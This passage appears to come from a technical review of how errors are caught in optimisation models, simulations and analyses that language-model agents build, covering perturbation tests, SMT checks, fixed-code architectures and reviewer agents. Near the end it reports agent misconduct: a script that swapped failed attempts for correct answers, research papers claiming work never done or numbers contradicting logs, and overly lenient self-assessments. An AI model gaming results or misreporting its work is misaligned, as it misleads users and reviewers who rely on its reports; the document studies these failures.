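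A different threshold would not solve the problem, because the change in these examples is exactly zero. Any threshold above zero produces a false alarm, and a threshold of zero never flags anything. Li and Hai rebuilt ReLoop's tests, without the repair stage, and ran them on 326 correct models from NL4OPT, a set of short word problems. The tests wrongly flagged 54.9 per cent of the models.

False alarms can reduce accuracy if a system acts on them. In another experiment, Qwen2.5-7B wrote eight models for each problem in MAMO EasyLP, and a majority vote among their answers was right 43.6 per cent of the time. Removing flagged models before the vote lowered accuracy to 29.8 per cent, because the threshold test had flagged many correct ones.

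### Tests that a correct model always passes

Li and Hai replace the threshold with rules they prove from optimisation theory. First, a language model labels every number in the request as a capacity, a requirement, a rate, a cost, a reward or a ratio. In the workshop, the 100 machine hours and the van's 80 pieces are capacities, and the 30 lamps are a requirement. The machine times of two hours and one hour are rates, and the profits of $40 and $30 are rewards. A rule such as "at least a third of the pieces must be lamps" would contain a ratio.

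Direction tests work like the contract for 10 lamps. Raising a capacity or a reward can never lower the best profit, and raising a requirement or the machine time a product needs can never increase it.

Curvature tests compare a model's best results at three equally spaced values of a capacity or requirement. With 100, 110 and 120 machine hours, the workshop's best profit is $2,400, $2,700 and $2,800. The first ten extra hours add $300 and the next ten only $100, because by then the van is full and the workshop can only replace clocks with lamps. If a model allows fractions and uses the capacity only as a limit, equal increases in capacity bring equal or shrinking gains. Growing gains mean that the model uses the number incorrectly, for instance as a multiplier. The tests always allow fractions, since whole-number rules can make the gains uneven even in a correct model.

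Limit tests change a number so much that the exact result is known from theory. The contract for 60 lamps is one such test and a capacity of zero is another, and both must leave the workshop without a feasible plan. A third test raises the machine time for a clock to a million hours. This must give the same result as removing clocks from the problem, which is 50 lamps and a profit of $2,000. If the code contains a fixed 1 instead of reading the machine time from the data, the profit stays at $2,400 and the test fails. In a problem that minimises cost, setting every requirement to zero should usually bring the cost to zero.

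An exchange test swaps all the numbers of two interchangeable items and checks that the best profit stays the same. Without the contract, lamps and clocks differ only in their numbers, so the workshop's best profit is $2,600 whether lamps earn $40 and take two hours or clocks do. If the agent enters the profit on lamps in cents and the profit on clocks in dollars, the model's solution is 50 lamps, with a calculated profit of 200,000. After the swap, the solution is 80 lamps, with a calculated profit of 240,000. The difference between the two profits exposes the error.

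All these tests are sound, meaning a correct model passes them whatever its data. A failed test proves that the model doesn't use a number in the role its label gives it, and identifies that number. A wrong model can also pass, so passing doesn't prove that a model is correct. None of the 326 correct models failed a test. An audit took about 25 solver calls and 0.014 seconds on average.

### Errors that pass every test

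Li and Hai also prove that tests of this kind can't detect certain errors. If a model doubles every profit, the best plan stays the same, so they call the error harmless. But the owner would still read that the workshop will earn $4,800, and might take out a loan based on that figure.

Tests won't reveal an invented constraint that doesn't bind in any of them. A made-up limit of 500 clocks a week, for example, makes no difference to a workshop that can make only 40, but it could matter if the workshop grew.

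The most serious gap is that these tests can miss a single number that is wrong by a constant factor, such as the machine limit entered as 6,000 minutes when the production times are in hours. Raising the limit doesn't lower the profit, so the direction test passes. Cutting the limit to zero leaves no feasible plan, as it should, and so does adding a contract for a million lamps, because the van can't hold them. An exchange test can't help either, because the machine limit has no counterpart to swap with.

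The contract for 60 lamps would expose this error, because the model returns a plan worth $3,200 when no plan should be possible. But an automatic test that picks a very large number would miss the error, and only someone who had worked out the real limit would try 60.

### How many errors the tests find

To measure detection, Li and Hai made 6,947 altered versions of the correct models, each with one planted error. They ran the tests in annotated mode, with access to the expert formulation that comes with each problem, and in deployment mode, without that access, as with a real user's problem.

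| Planted error | Tests with an expert formulation | Tests without one | ReLoop-style threshold test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality reversed | 73.3% | 49.6% | 63.6% |
| Constraint left out | 42.9% | 0.0% | 86.8% |
| Two limits swapped | 41.4% | 16.5% | 62.9% |
| Objective term left out | 44.2% | 19.9% | 89.8% |
| Minimise and maximise confused | 100.0% | 100.0% | 56.4% |
| One number ten times too large | 38.8% | 38.5% | 78.4% |
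| No error | 0.0% | 0.0% | 54.9% |

The paper calls the first five rows core formulation errors. The tests found 56.1 per cent of these errors with the expert formulation and, going by the individual rates, about 29 per cent without it.

Missing constraints account for much of the fall. In deployment mode, Li and Hai skip the test that demands an infeasible result, because there is no way to tell, independently of the model, when a result should be infeasible. The remaining tests take their list of constraints from the model, so they cannot check a constraint that the agent forgot. This is a severe limitation for non-experts, since a forgotten constraint is one of the errors they are least likely to notice.

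Li and Hai partly make up for this with another safeguard. The language model must write its formulation in a restricted format that refers to the labelled numbers, and their software rejects any formulation that omits one. If the agent left out the contract but the list contained the 30, the software would reject the formulation.

A rule without a number of its own lacks this protection. In the bakery problem, a depot can ship crates only if the chain operates it. When Li and Hai deleted this rule for the Brook depot, the cost fell from $2,760 to $2,150 because the plan shipped crates from Brook but left out the $610 cost of running it. The model still passed every test. Comparing its cost with the known optimum would have exposed the error, but a real bakery doesn't have that figure.

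ReLoop can look for missing constraints without an expert formulation because it uses a language model to generate the expectations it tests against. The drawback is a high rate of false alarms, so a warning from a ReLoop-style test is weak evidence of a missing constraint. In the table, the test flags models with a missing constraint only about 1.6 times as often as correct ones.

### False alarms from misread text

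The proof that correct models always pass assumes that the labels are right. Suppose the language model labels the two hours in "a lamp takes two hours" as a capacity. The direction test then requires that raising the number from two to three doesn't lower the profit. In the correct model, this change makes each lamp take longer to make and the profit fall from $2,400 to $1,500, so the model fails the test even though only the label is wrong.

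This happened often when Qwen2.5-7B both labelled the numbers and wrote the models. On NL4OPT, 562 of its models gave the right value, but the tests flagged 155 of them. Li and Hai compared each of the 155 with the problem text, first using a language model and then checking many by hand. Of these, 119 represented the problem correctly. Another 31 were faulty, but not in the way the failed test indicated. The test identified a genuine error in only five. Mislabelled rates were a common cause of the false alarms. In other cases, Qwen had labelled a cost as part of the objective when the text used it in a budget limit.

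A simple consistency check removes most of these false alarms. If a number is labelled as a capacity but the model uses it as a multiplier, the software skips the tests that depend on the label. This cut the number of flagged models with the right value from 155 to 13, and 92 per cent of the remaining flags were on models with wrong values. But it also reduced the share of models with wrong values that the tests caught from 27.6 to 15.9 per cent, because a mismatch between label and model is sometimes a real error.

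Stronger language models make fewer labelling mistakes, but they also build fewer faulty optimisation models for the tests to catch. When DeepSeek-V4-flash did both the labelling and the modelling, the stricter version of the tests flagged 17 of its optimisation models on MAMO ComplexLP, and all 17 had wrong values. On NL4OPT, where nearly all its optimisation models were right, the version with the consistency check flagged only one.

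### Comparing the mathematics with the code

An agent usually writes the formulation twice, first as mathematics and then as code, and the two can differ. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ORSMT*, check this with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. Their software translates the written mathematics into exact formulas, captures the model that the code actually passes to the optimisation solver, and asks two questions:

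- Is there a plan that the mathematics allows and the code forbids?
- Is there a plan that the code allows and the mathematics forbids?

If the answer to both questions is no, the mathematics and the code allow exactly the same plans. The software then checks whether they also rank those plans in the same order. These checks cover every possible plan, whereas a perturbation test covers only the cases it tries.

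For the workshop model whose code omits the contract, the answer to the second question is yes. The software returns a plan, such as 20 lamps and 60 clocks, and shows that the plan breaks the contract constraint.

The comparison can also find errors that don't affect the answer. In one benchmark problem, Qwen2.5-14B had to choose how many boats, planes, trains and trucks to make. Its mathematics required at least as many planes as boats, while its code required at least as many boats as planes. Both versions gave the best value of 623, because the best plan is to make 89 trains and nothing else. ReLoop approved the program, but the SMT solver found a plan with a single plane that the code wrongly excluded, and a plan with a boat and a train that the mathematics excluded. This shows that the two versions differ, but not which one matches the request.

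Zhang and colleagues applied this to 18,204 outputs, one from each of six Qwen2.5 models on 3,034 problems. The mathematics and the code matched in 7,867 outputs and provably differed in 1,905. The software could not determine whether the rest matched, in many cases because the code or the mathematics was unusable. Differences were rarer in larger models, falling from 33.2 per cent of outputs for the smallest (1.5 billion parameters) to 3.4 per cent for the largest (72 billion). Current models are much stronger, so they probably make this mistake less often.

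When the mathematics and the code disagree, ORSMT can generate one from the other. These repairs raised the share of outputs whose mathematics and code match from 43.2 to 88.2 per cent. The share that also had the right answer rose from 25.2 to 40.2 per cent, so more than half of the matching pairs still solved the wrong problem.

The gain in right answers is also weak evidence about silent errors, because in this experiment ORSMT kept every numerical answer that the original program had returned, right or wrong. All 2,378 newly correct answers therefore replaced outputs with no numerical result, which a user would have noticed anyway. A separate test on the 1,905 mismatched outputs allowed answers to change. After repair by ORSMT, 50.9 per cent were both matched and correct, compared with 44.8 per cent for ReLoop and 49.4 per cent for Opt-Verifier, a system of language-model checkers. The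 difference from Opt-Verifier could be due to chance.

The mathematics and the code can match and both be wrong, because the same language model wrote them from the same reading of the request. In one problem, a user wants the cheapest mix of four tour packages that meets two capacity limits and two minimum quality standards. The smallest Qwen2.5 model left both quality standards out of the mathematics and the code, so the cheapest plan was to buy nothing. It also left one capacity limit out of the mathematics but not the code. ORSMT found and repaired that mismatch, but the cheapest plan in both versions was still to buy nothing. With the quality standards restored, the cheapest plan costs $16,300.

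To catch a shared omission, the software needs a third version of the requirements to compare with the other two. Zhang and colleagues take it from the benchmark's reference formulation where they can, but a real user doesn't have a reference formulation. Without one, a language model has to propose the requirements, and the false alarms return. When a language model reviewed 1,452 repaired plans requirement by requirement, it flagged 71 per cent of those with wrong answers and 43 per cent of those with right ones. The study used Qwen2.5-14B for its repairs and apparently for this review too.

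The exact comparison is also limited to linear models, and it is slower on larger ones. Within ten seconds per problem, the software decided more than 99 per cent of the problems with up to 99 constraints, but only four of the 14 with 1,000 or more.

### Checkers that are language models

Some rules contain no number and aren't stated in the request. *Opt-Verifier* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of moving as much water as possible through a network of reservoirs. The water that enters an intermediate reservoir has to leave it, but the request doesn't include this rule, and GPT-4o-mini left it out. Tests that change numbers from the text can't find that omission, but someone who recognises the type of problem can, and so can a language model.

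Opt-Verifier uses GPT-4o-mini to make two checks. For the first, one agent summarises the structure that the request implies, another summarises the structure of the finished model without relying on the request, and a third compares the summaries. For the second, one agent describes the solution in ordinary language and another judges whether it makes sense, for instance whether more water leaves a reservoir than enters it. Another agent then revises the model. On five benchmarks, the system was right 64.3 per cent of the time on average, compared with 32.7 per cent for a standard prompt. Part of the gain may come from the summary of the request's structure, because the agent that writes the model receives it before starting. These figures describe the whole system, so they don't show how often the checkers were right.

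The experiments by Zhang and colleagues suggest that the checkers raise many false alarms when they run on weaker models. In their reproduction, which appears to have used Qwen2.5-14B, the check on solutions objected to 7,001 of the 7,867 outputs whose mathematics and code matched. At most 3,279 of these outputs had wrong answers, so at least 3,722 of the objections were to correct answers. Opt-Verifier's revisions gained 2,139 correct answers but lost 511. In one case, the checker rejected an optimal plan that cost 34 because it put the cost of an alternative at 34 too, although the alternative's costs add up to 37.

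OptArgus tries to reduce false alarms by dividing the work. A coordinating agent sends each case to specialist agents for errors in the objective, variables, constraints or implementation. Each specialist gets the list of error types in its own area, and fixed rules merge duplicates and drop weakly supported findings. Li and colleagues compared this system with a single agent that had the same list and ran on the same language model, DeepSeek-V3.2. OptArgus raised no objection to 85.3 per cent of 484 correct models, compared with 48.3 per cent for the single agent. On planted errors, OptArgus's first finding named the right error family in 76.7 per cent of cases and the exact type in 40.3 per cent.

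The results were weaker on errors that language models had made themselves. OptArgus had an F1 score of 0.617, and the single agent had 0.521. The F1 score combines the share of faulty models found with the share of alarms that are justified, and a perfect score is 1. If those two shares were equal for OptArgus, it would miss about 38 per cent of the faulty models, and about 38 per cent of its alarms would be false.

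Li and Hai compared their tests with language models that judged whether a formulation was correct. The comparison used 132 formulations with planted errors and 60 correct ones.

| Checker | Altered models flagged | Correct models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Hai's tests | 47.7% | 0.0% |
| ReLoop-style threshold test | 78.8% | 56.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.1% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 43.2% | 1.7% |
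| DeepSeek-V4-flash, one judgement | 91.7% | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash, majority of five | 93.2% | 11.7% |

The 60 correct models had already passed the tests, so the 0.0 per cent in the first row was guaranteed. Twenty-four of the altered models contained changes that the tests provably can't detect, such as doubling the whole objective. The tests detected 58.3 per cent of the remaining altered models.

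If real errors resembled the planted ones, the strongest language model, DeepSeek-V4-flash, would be a better filter than the tests in deployment mode. If 20 of every 100 optimisation models were wrong, a majority of five judgements by DeepSeek-V4-flash would flag about 19 of the 20, along with nine of the 80 correct ones. About 2 per cent of the optimisation models that passed would be wrong. The tests would flag about six of the 20 and, if the labels were right, none of the 80, so about 15 per cent of those that passed would be wrong.

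The language model did worse on formulations written by Qwen2.5-7B. With a single judgement per formulation, DeepSeek-V4-flash rejected 96.5 per cent of those with wrong values, but also 35.6 per cent of those with right ones. In the planted-error comparison, most of its false alarms were correct formulations that it flagged for allowing fractions instead of requiring whole numbers.

Adding the tests to the language model's majority of five increases coverage only slightly. Of the 108 planted errors that the tests could in principle detect, the two approaches together found 106. Of these, 62 were found by both, 43 only by the language model, and one only by the tests.

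The main advantage of the tests is that they provide evidence a non-expert can judge. When Li and Hai swapped a depot's capacity with a store's demand in the bakery model, the tests showed that raising the capacity made the problem infeasible and raising the demand made the plan cheaper. The bakery's owner can see that neither result makes sense and can check whether the software has mistaken a capacity for a demand. If a language model instead flags the form of a constraint as wrong, the owner needs someone who can read the formulation to decide whether the model is right.

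## Restricting an agent's choices and checking each stage

Li and Hai's tests apply to an optimisation model that already exists. Developers can also prevent errors earlier by taking decisions away from the language model and writing them into fixed code, which always gives the same output for the same input. In these systems, the language model interprets the request and proposes steps or settings. The fixed code checks the proposal, converts units, runs the solver and records what happened.

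Lim, Jeon and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Agentic programs as an emerging form of scientific software* that code should handle whatever a programmer can reduce to explicit rules, and the language model should decide only what depends on context. Code then tests the consequences of each decision. Their program DeMARS builds atom-by-atom models of disordered crystals, for which experiments report only average positions. In one crystal, each chromium atom has four neighbours, a mixture of oxygen and fluorine, and the published data don't show which is which. Claude Sonnet 5 reasoned from the electric charges that every chromium atom should have exactly one fluorine neighbour. Code then built structures with and without this rule. Without it, random placement gave 18 of 48 chromium atoms either no fluorine neighbours or more than one. Enforcing the rule lowered the energy of the crystal, which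 supports the model's reasoning.

For 100 randomly chosen crystals, DeMARS built 93 structures that the researchers judged chemically reasonable. Six of the seven failures still gave X-ray patterns that roughly matched those of the original structures, so comparing the patterns alone would probably have missed them. Lim and colleagues accept that fixed checks can't always catch missing chemistry.

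### Four kinds of failure in a carbon-storage simulation

*Reliability by Architecture* applies the same division of labour to GEOS, a simulator of fluids and rock deep underground, on problems about storing carbon dioxide. GEOS reads its instructions from an input file whose format allows roughly 275 types of element and nearly 3,000 settings. The paper distinguishes four ways in which a language model goes wrong when it writes or repairs such a file:

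| Failure | Example | What handles it |
|---|---|---|
| GEOS cannot accept part of the file | An obsolete setting | Documentation and examples for the language model, then code that corrects the structure |
| Every part is legal, but the whole is inconsistent or differs from the request | A sealing layer as permeable as the storage rock | Code that calculates starting conditions and compares the file with the request |
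| A repair damages something that worked | A deleted event that the solver needs | Small edits, each checked before the next run |
| The simulation finishes with an error in it | The wrong injection rate | Physics checks, and a comparison of the results with the request |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote input files for two test problems, one with a plume of carbon dioxide rising through rock and one with a pair of wells. The researchers added the parts of the system one at a time and tested each version ten times on each problem. They accepted a simulation only if it ran to the end, passed the physics checks and matched the request.

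| Version | Files with a legal structure | Accepted simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Documentation and examples added | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Structural corrections added | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Calculated starting conditions and well controls added | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Documentation mostly solved a problem that GEOS would have reported anyway. In the third version, all ten plume files still did not set the requested initial pressure and temperature, and nine of the ten two-well files had well pressures that were inconsistent with the pressure in the rock.

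Fixed code does better here because the right values follow from a calculation. If the density of still water is constant, its pressure at depth z is

p = p₀ + ρgz

where p₀ is the pressure at the top, ρ the density and g the acceleration due to gravity. With brine at 1,050 kilograms per cubic metre, the pressure 2,000 metres down is about 20.7 megapascals. With fresh water at 1,000, it is about 19.7, and a simulator could run with either. In the last version, code calculated the pressure from the fluid model that GEOS itself uses, so the language model never had to estimate it.

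The last step depends on the structural corrections, even though they seem to add nothing in the table. When the researchers reran 20 saved files with the calculated conditions but without the corrections, they accepted only nine. They had also used both test problems while writing the rules, so the perfect score shows that the rules work on the problems they were written for. The researchers call for tests on problems not used in development.

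Automatic repairs also need limits. During development, an automatic rewrite of a whole file removed some warnings but also deleted the event that drove the solver, so GEOS exited without calculating any time steps. For supplied files, the system now allows only local edits, and code checks that the required parts are still there. The researchers put one fault into each of three working files, and one edit was enough each time to restore a simulation that passed. They had chosen faults that the system was built to repair, so this isn't a general success rate.

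The clearest example of a silent error came from a request to inject 2 kilograms of carbon dioxide per second for 1,460 days, then stop and keep monitoring until day 3,650. The language model's files used 5 or 10 kilograms per second and kept injecting after day 1,460. The mass-balance check passed because the carbon dioxide stored underground equalled the amount injected. But injecting 5 kilograms per second for all 3,650 days would put about 1.58 billion kilograms underground, compared with the 252 million the user requested.

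The code can catch this only by comparing the rate and dates in the file with the request. After the researchers added that comparison and code that builds the injection schedule, five complete runs all followed the request. But the language model still extracts the requested values from the user's text, so a misreading could enter both the file and the comparison.

### Climate analyses from tested modules

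*Can We Trust LLMs for Complex Earth System Model Analysis?* (Zhou, Qian and Leung, 2026) describes ESFlow, a system in which an LLM agent chooses from 24 tools for analysing land and rivers in a climate model. Each tool does one job, such as extracting rainfall, averaging it over a river basin or drawing a map. The agent writes a workflow file rather than analysis code. The file is in YAML, a plain-text format of names and values, and lists the tools, their settings, and which output goes into which input. A typical file has about 15 lines and calls hundreds or thousands of lines of code maintained by experts.

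Fixed code checks the workflow against the catalogue and then runs it. If a step fails, the code skips every step that depends on it, so the user sees a gap instead of a result based on incomplete data. The code also saves the workflow with the exact software version, so anyone with the tools can repeat the analysis without a language model.

Six language models attempted seven tasks of 3 to 23 steps, four times each, by composing tools. They then attempted the same tasks by writing Python programs from equivalent background information. That made 168 runs per method. When a run crashed, the model saw the error message and had up to three attempts to fix the problem.

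| Outcome | Tools, first attempt | Tools, after repair | Free code, first attempt | Free code, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 137 | 143 | 9 | 15 |
| Silent failure | 8 | 8 | 27 | 66 |
| Obvious failure | 0 | 3 | 21 | 37 |
| Crash | 23 | 14 | 111 | 50 |

Letting the models repair crashes made free code more dangerous for anyone who can't check it. Of the 61 crashes the models fixed, 39 became silent failures and only six became correct results. After repair, 66 of the 81 plausible-looking results from free code were wrong, compared with eight of 151 from the tools. The three strongest models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, produced 26 of the 39 new silent failures. With the tools and repair, the same three models got all 84 runs right.

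However, the comparison favours the tools. A result counted as correct only if its numbers exactly matched those from a hand-made workflow, apparently built from the same tools. A program that made a different but defensible choice would have counted as a failure. In one run, GPT-5's program came within 1 to 2 per cent of the reference but ignored that coastal grid cells are partly ocean, a mistake that is small for some purposes. The models also had to write each program in one go, without exploring the data first as coding agents normally do. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that other prompts would have given different figures for freely written code.

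Asking several models would not have exposed many of these errors, because different models made the same ones. In the simplest task, five of the six models averaged daily river flow by month before looking for extremes, which smooths out floods.

All eight silent failures with the tools came from o4-mini, which used valid tools with the wrong settings. In one task that covered 1985–1989, it wrote `years: [1985, 1989]` in all four runs, so the workflow analysed two years instead of five. The mistake is easy to find in a short file, but a lay reader would probably read the entry as the range they had asked for. Separate settings for the first and last year would have prevented the mistake.

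### When no module fits

ESFlow's tools can't analyse the ocean or the atmosphere. The agent should tell the user when a request is beyond these tools, but Zhou and colleagues found that some language models still built a workflow from whatever tools were available.

Suppose a user asks how much groundwater a river basin has lost, and the catalogue covers only rainfall, evaporation and runoff. The agent could subtract evaporation and runoff from rainfall, but that gives the change in all the water the basin stores, including snow and soil moisture. The result would not be the groundwater loss the user asked for, even if every tool worked correctly.

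An expert can fill such a gap by writing a new tool and 10 to 15 lines of description. Language models can draft the tool, and a few tests on known inputs are often enough for something so small. But someone has to know the right output, and a non-expert user doesn't.

The descriptions also have to be clear. One entry offered several evaporation datasets without naming their variables, and every language model chose the wrong variable. The problem disappeared when the researchers cut the list to one dataset per quantity and added the variable's name. The tools also need maintenance, because an update to the climate model could change a variable while the old tool keeps running and returns wrong numbers.

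Zhou and colleagues designed ESFlow for users who know which variables, measures and datasets suit their question and who check the settings. It removes many programming errors from the analysis, but errors of scientific judgement remain.

### A contract before the calculation starts

*LatticeMind* (Vegh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent more freedom. The system runs density functional theory calculations, and its agents write the input files themselves but have to commit to a plan first.

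Many of these calculations depend on the results of others. For example, to find how many electron states a metal has at each energy, one run calculates and saves the electron density, and the next run has to load that file. A language model can write valid input files for both runs but fail to make the second one load the saved density.

LatticeMind therefore starts with a workflow contract that lists the stages, the files each stage needs and produces, the links between stages, and the checks that must pass before each stage runs. After the agents write the input files, fixed code checks the files against the contract and the solver's rules, such as which settings exist and what values they accept. If a check fails, the agent responsible gets the specific error and tries again, up to a fixed limit. The solver starts only when all the checks have passed.

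With GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the system reproduced all 44 reference values in a benchmark for the solver RESCU. Thirteen of the 132 runs needed one repair. To see which parts mattered, the researchers ran several versions with GPT-5.4-mini, three times on each of 23 mostly harder cases:

| Version | Runs that passed |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0% |
| With documentation | 1.4% |
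| With documentation and contract | 58.0% |
| With documentation, contract and gate | 79.7% |
| Full system, with repair before the solver runs | 100% |
| Full system without the contract | 87.0% |
| Full system without the gate | 58.0% |
| No gate, repair only after a failed run | 71.0% |

The contract brings the largest gain when the system is still simple. Removing it from the full system lowers performance by only 13 points, because the gate and the repairs catch many of the same errors. Removing the gate lowers performance by 42 points, but this also disables the repairs, which depend on the gate's error messages.

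According to the paper, the gate in the fourth version only rejects faulty files. Rejecting files can't explain why failures became successes at this step in the table, so the gate probably also converts misnamed settings into ones that RESCU recognises.

Checking before the run also used fewer tokens (the units of text that a language model processes). The full system used about 49,000 tokens per successful result, compared with about 102,000 for the version that made repairs only after a failed run.

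The perfect score warrants some caution because the researchers adapted the benchmark from tutorials and documentation that also supplied many of the gate's rules. But the design passed all 19 cases for a second solver, VASP, after they replaced the solver-specific rules and documents.

A calculation can pass the gate even if its physics is inadequate. Code can confirm from the files that the second run loads the right density, but it can't determine whether the grid was fine enough. Vegh and colleagues write that physical validity still requires "solver-based convergence testing, assessment of model adequacy, and expert review". In a convergence test, someone repeats the calculation on finer grids until the result stops changing. Assessing model adequacy means judging whether the theory suits the material. The DREAMS calculation that put carbon monoxide in the wrong place on platinum could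 have passed such a gate, because its steps were complete and its error came from the functional.

The same limit applies to the paper's demonstration, a study of a catalyst that uses sunlight to split water. Experts designed the study, and LatticeMind reconstructed its 23 input files. To make reliable predictions, the researchers would still have to include the surrounding liquid and temperature effects, run more convergence tests, and try other positions for the metal cluster on the surface.

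### What a program can check in a simulation

Code can run some physical checks without an expert present, but an expert has to choose the checks and set their limits. The graphene researcher's criteria for each stage were checks of this kind.

| Check | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Adding a pressure to a length, or minutes to hours, if the numbers carry their units | A wrong number in the right unit |
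| Permitted ranges | A negative density or a porosity above 1 | A plausible value in the wrong place |
| Conservation balance | Mass or energy that appears or disappears | A balanced simulation of the wrong amount |
| Limiting case | A result that should be zero when a load or reaction is switched off, but isn't | An error that vanishes in the same limit, such as a wrong reaction rate |
| Mesh and time-step refinement | Numerical error that shrinks with smaller cells or steps | Wrong equations, whose solution also settles down |
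| Comparison with a known solution | Mistakes in the equations and methods that the test case uses | Physics that the test case leaves out |
| Comparison with the request | A wrong rate, material or duration | Anything the user didn't mention |

*Reliability by Architecture* tested what the physics checks miss by planting seven faults in a working GEOS file and switching off the input checks. Four faults stopped GEOS at the start, and the physics checks caught a fifth, a porosity of 1.8. They missed a negative density for the solid rock because they looked only at the fluid's density. They also missed a sealing layer as permeable as the storage rock, because it made no difference to any output they examined in the period simulated.

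Refining only the mesh can make a result look converged when shorter time steps would still reduce the error. Another GEOS test simulated a load squeezing water out of a column of soil, a problem with a known solution. With 40 cells and time steps of up to 0.25 seconds, the largest pressure error was 1.05 per cent. Doubling the number of cells reduced it only to 0.99 per cent. With time steps a quarter as long, it fell to 0.33 per cent. This test covers a single fluid in deforming soil, so it does not check the equations for mixtures of carbon dioxide and brine.

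Results for realistic problems may not match a published reference, even when an expert wrote the input. The researchers reran an expert's file for a carbon-storage benchmark and compared seven quantities with the published results from the same simulator. One agreed to within 1.6 per cent, while the errors in the other six ranged from 50 to 168 per cent. A non-expert who saw such a mismatch would not know which result to trust.

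### A second agent as reviewer

Developers often add a second agent to look for mistakes that no fixed rule covers. *Reliability by Architecture* tested such a reviewer, also running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 12 valid input files and 12 matching files that each contradicted the request. The reviewer caught all 12 contradictions but approved only one valid file and sent the other 11 to a person. If ten of every 100 files were wrong, a reviewer like this would send more than 90 of the 100 to a person, saving that person hardly any work. Before the test, the researchers had decided that the reviewer must approve at least 11 of the valid files, and they left it out of their main results.

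A checker may do better if it didn't produce the work. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) evaluates a business agent made by Dastidar's own company, so the results need outside confirmation. On 400 spreadsheet tasks, a small, separately trained checker prevented six failures. Claude Opus 4.6, which had edited the spreadsheets, prevented only two when it checked its own work.

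The checker found about a fifth of the errors and fixed three-quarters of those it found. These rates make a large difference to the ten-step workflow described earlier, in which each step was right 95 per cent of the time. Catching and repairing four errors in five raised the chance of a correct result from 60 to 90 per cent. With Dastidar's rates, the reliability of each step rises only to 95.75 per cent, and the chance that all ten are right is

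0.9575¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

Yue Shen's team used three agents in a protein design competition, one to coordinate, one to carry out the work and one to review it. According to Shen's account, summarised in *No. 036* of the newsletter The Hallway Track (Torres, 2026), the reviewer helped but couldn't guarantee correct work because the agents made some of the same assumptions.

### Reviewers that run the code

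*A Society of AI Scientists* (Schmidgall, Ahmad and colleagues, November 2026) compared agents that only read papers with agents that also ran the code. Maier (2026) describes the experiment in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents in 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies and reviewed each other's work. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. Most of the studies trained or tested small language models, so other agents could rerun them.

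In the agents' own journal, referees that read only the text found the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts. They also raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because these disclosed the limitation. An objection from such a referee is therefore weak evidence of whether a paper is sound.

A guest editor turned 276 of the criticisms into scripts and ran them on the papers' data to find out which ones mattered. The main conclusion no longer held in 77 of the 156 cases where the referee had called the problem major, and in 24 of the 120 called minor. Separately, an agent read the code of three submissions and found that in each case the code did not do what the paper claimed. One script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

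Agents were much less reliable at interpreting results. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68 per cent presented this as proof that there was no effect. Some agents also mistook technical faults for discoveries, and once plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service as a "collapse" in performance. Rerunning the code in such a case could reproduce the numbers exactly without correcting the wrong conclusion.

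The problem also affects recent models working on physical science. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 15 open research problems in fields such as plasma physics and computational chemistry, mostly from scientists connected with US national laboratories. Nine agents each wrote a paper on every problem and submitted their code and logs. GPT-6 Astra then judged the 135 papers against conditions that the scientists had set and the agents had seen in advance.

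No paper met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check. The most common reasons were claims about work the agent had never done, mismatches between the paper and the code, and numbers that contradicted the records. Eleven of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers passed the integrity check, as did six of GPT-5.6 Sol's and four of Claude Opus 5.5's. The other six agents, including those running on Claude Fable 5 and Kimi-K3, had no papers that passed. Someone who read only the manuscripts would have been unlikely to find these failures, because the evidence was in the code and logs. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) reports that 58 of the agents' 64 self-assessments were too lenient.

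A paper failed if it broke even one integrity condition, so the figure of 114 doesn't count papers with a false main result. GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and the most successful contestant, and it may have favoured its own papers. But *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which looks for misattributed numbers in the same papers, notes that the judge graded each paper four times and had to cite evidence for its verdicts, so other people can check the verdicts.

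*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) found a similar gap between the claims in papers and the evidence in their files. When reviewers saw the code and results as well as the paper, scores fell by 0.85 points for Claude Code, 0.42 for Codex and 0.86 for Kimi Code.

*Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026) proposes that journals and conferences run the submitted code themselves and show reviewers a summary of the results before they read the authors' account. Authors could correct the code or reply to the summary, but they couldn't rewrite the summary.

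Developers could build reports for non-experts in the same way. Fixed code would fill in the settings, the solver's status and the outcome of every check, and the agent would write only the explanation. Paimon reported an unconverged lithium result without a warning, but a report built this way would have listed the straight-line fit as a failed check.

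## When an agent should ask, stop or call an expert

Many of the checks described so far compare a computation with the user's request, so they can't catch a gap in the request itself. When a request has such a gap, the agent can guess, ask the user, stop, or escalate (pass the decision to a qualified person before the work continues).

### Requests with more than one valid reading

Suppose a user wants the steady temperature in the middle of a metal bar. The bar is a metre long, its sides are insulated, and one end is at 100 °C. In the steady state the temperature T obeys d²T/dx² = 0, so it follows a straight line:

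T = 100 + cx

The value of c depends on the condition at the other end, which the user didn't specify. If something holds that end at 25 °C, c is −75 and the middle is at 62.5 °C. If the end is insulated, no heat flows, c is zero and the middle is at 100 °C. Both boundary conditions are valid, and a solver converges with either.

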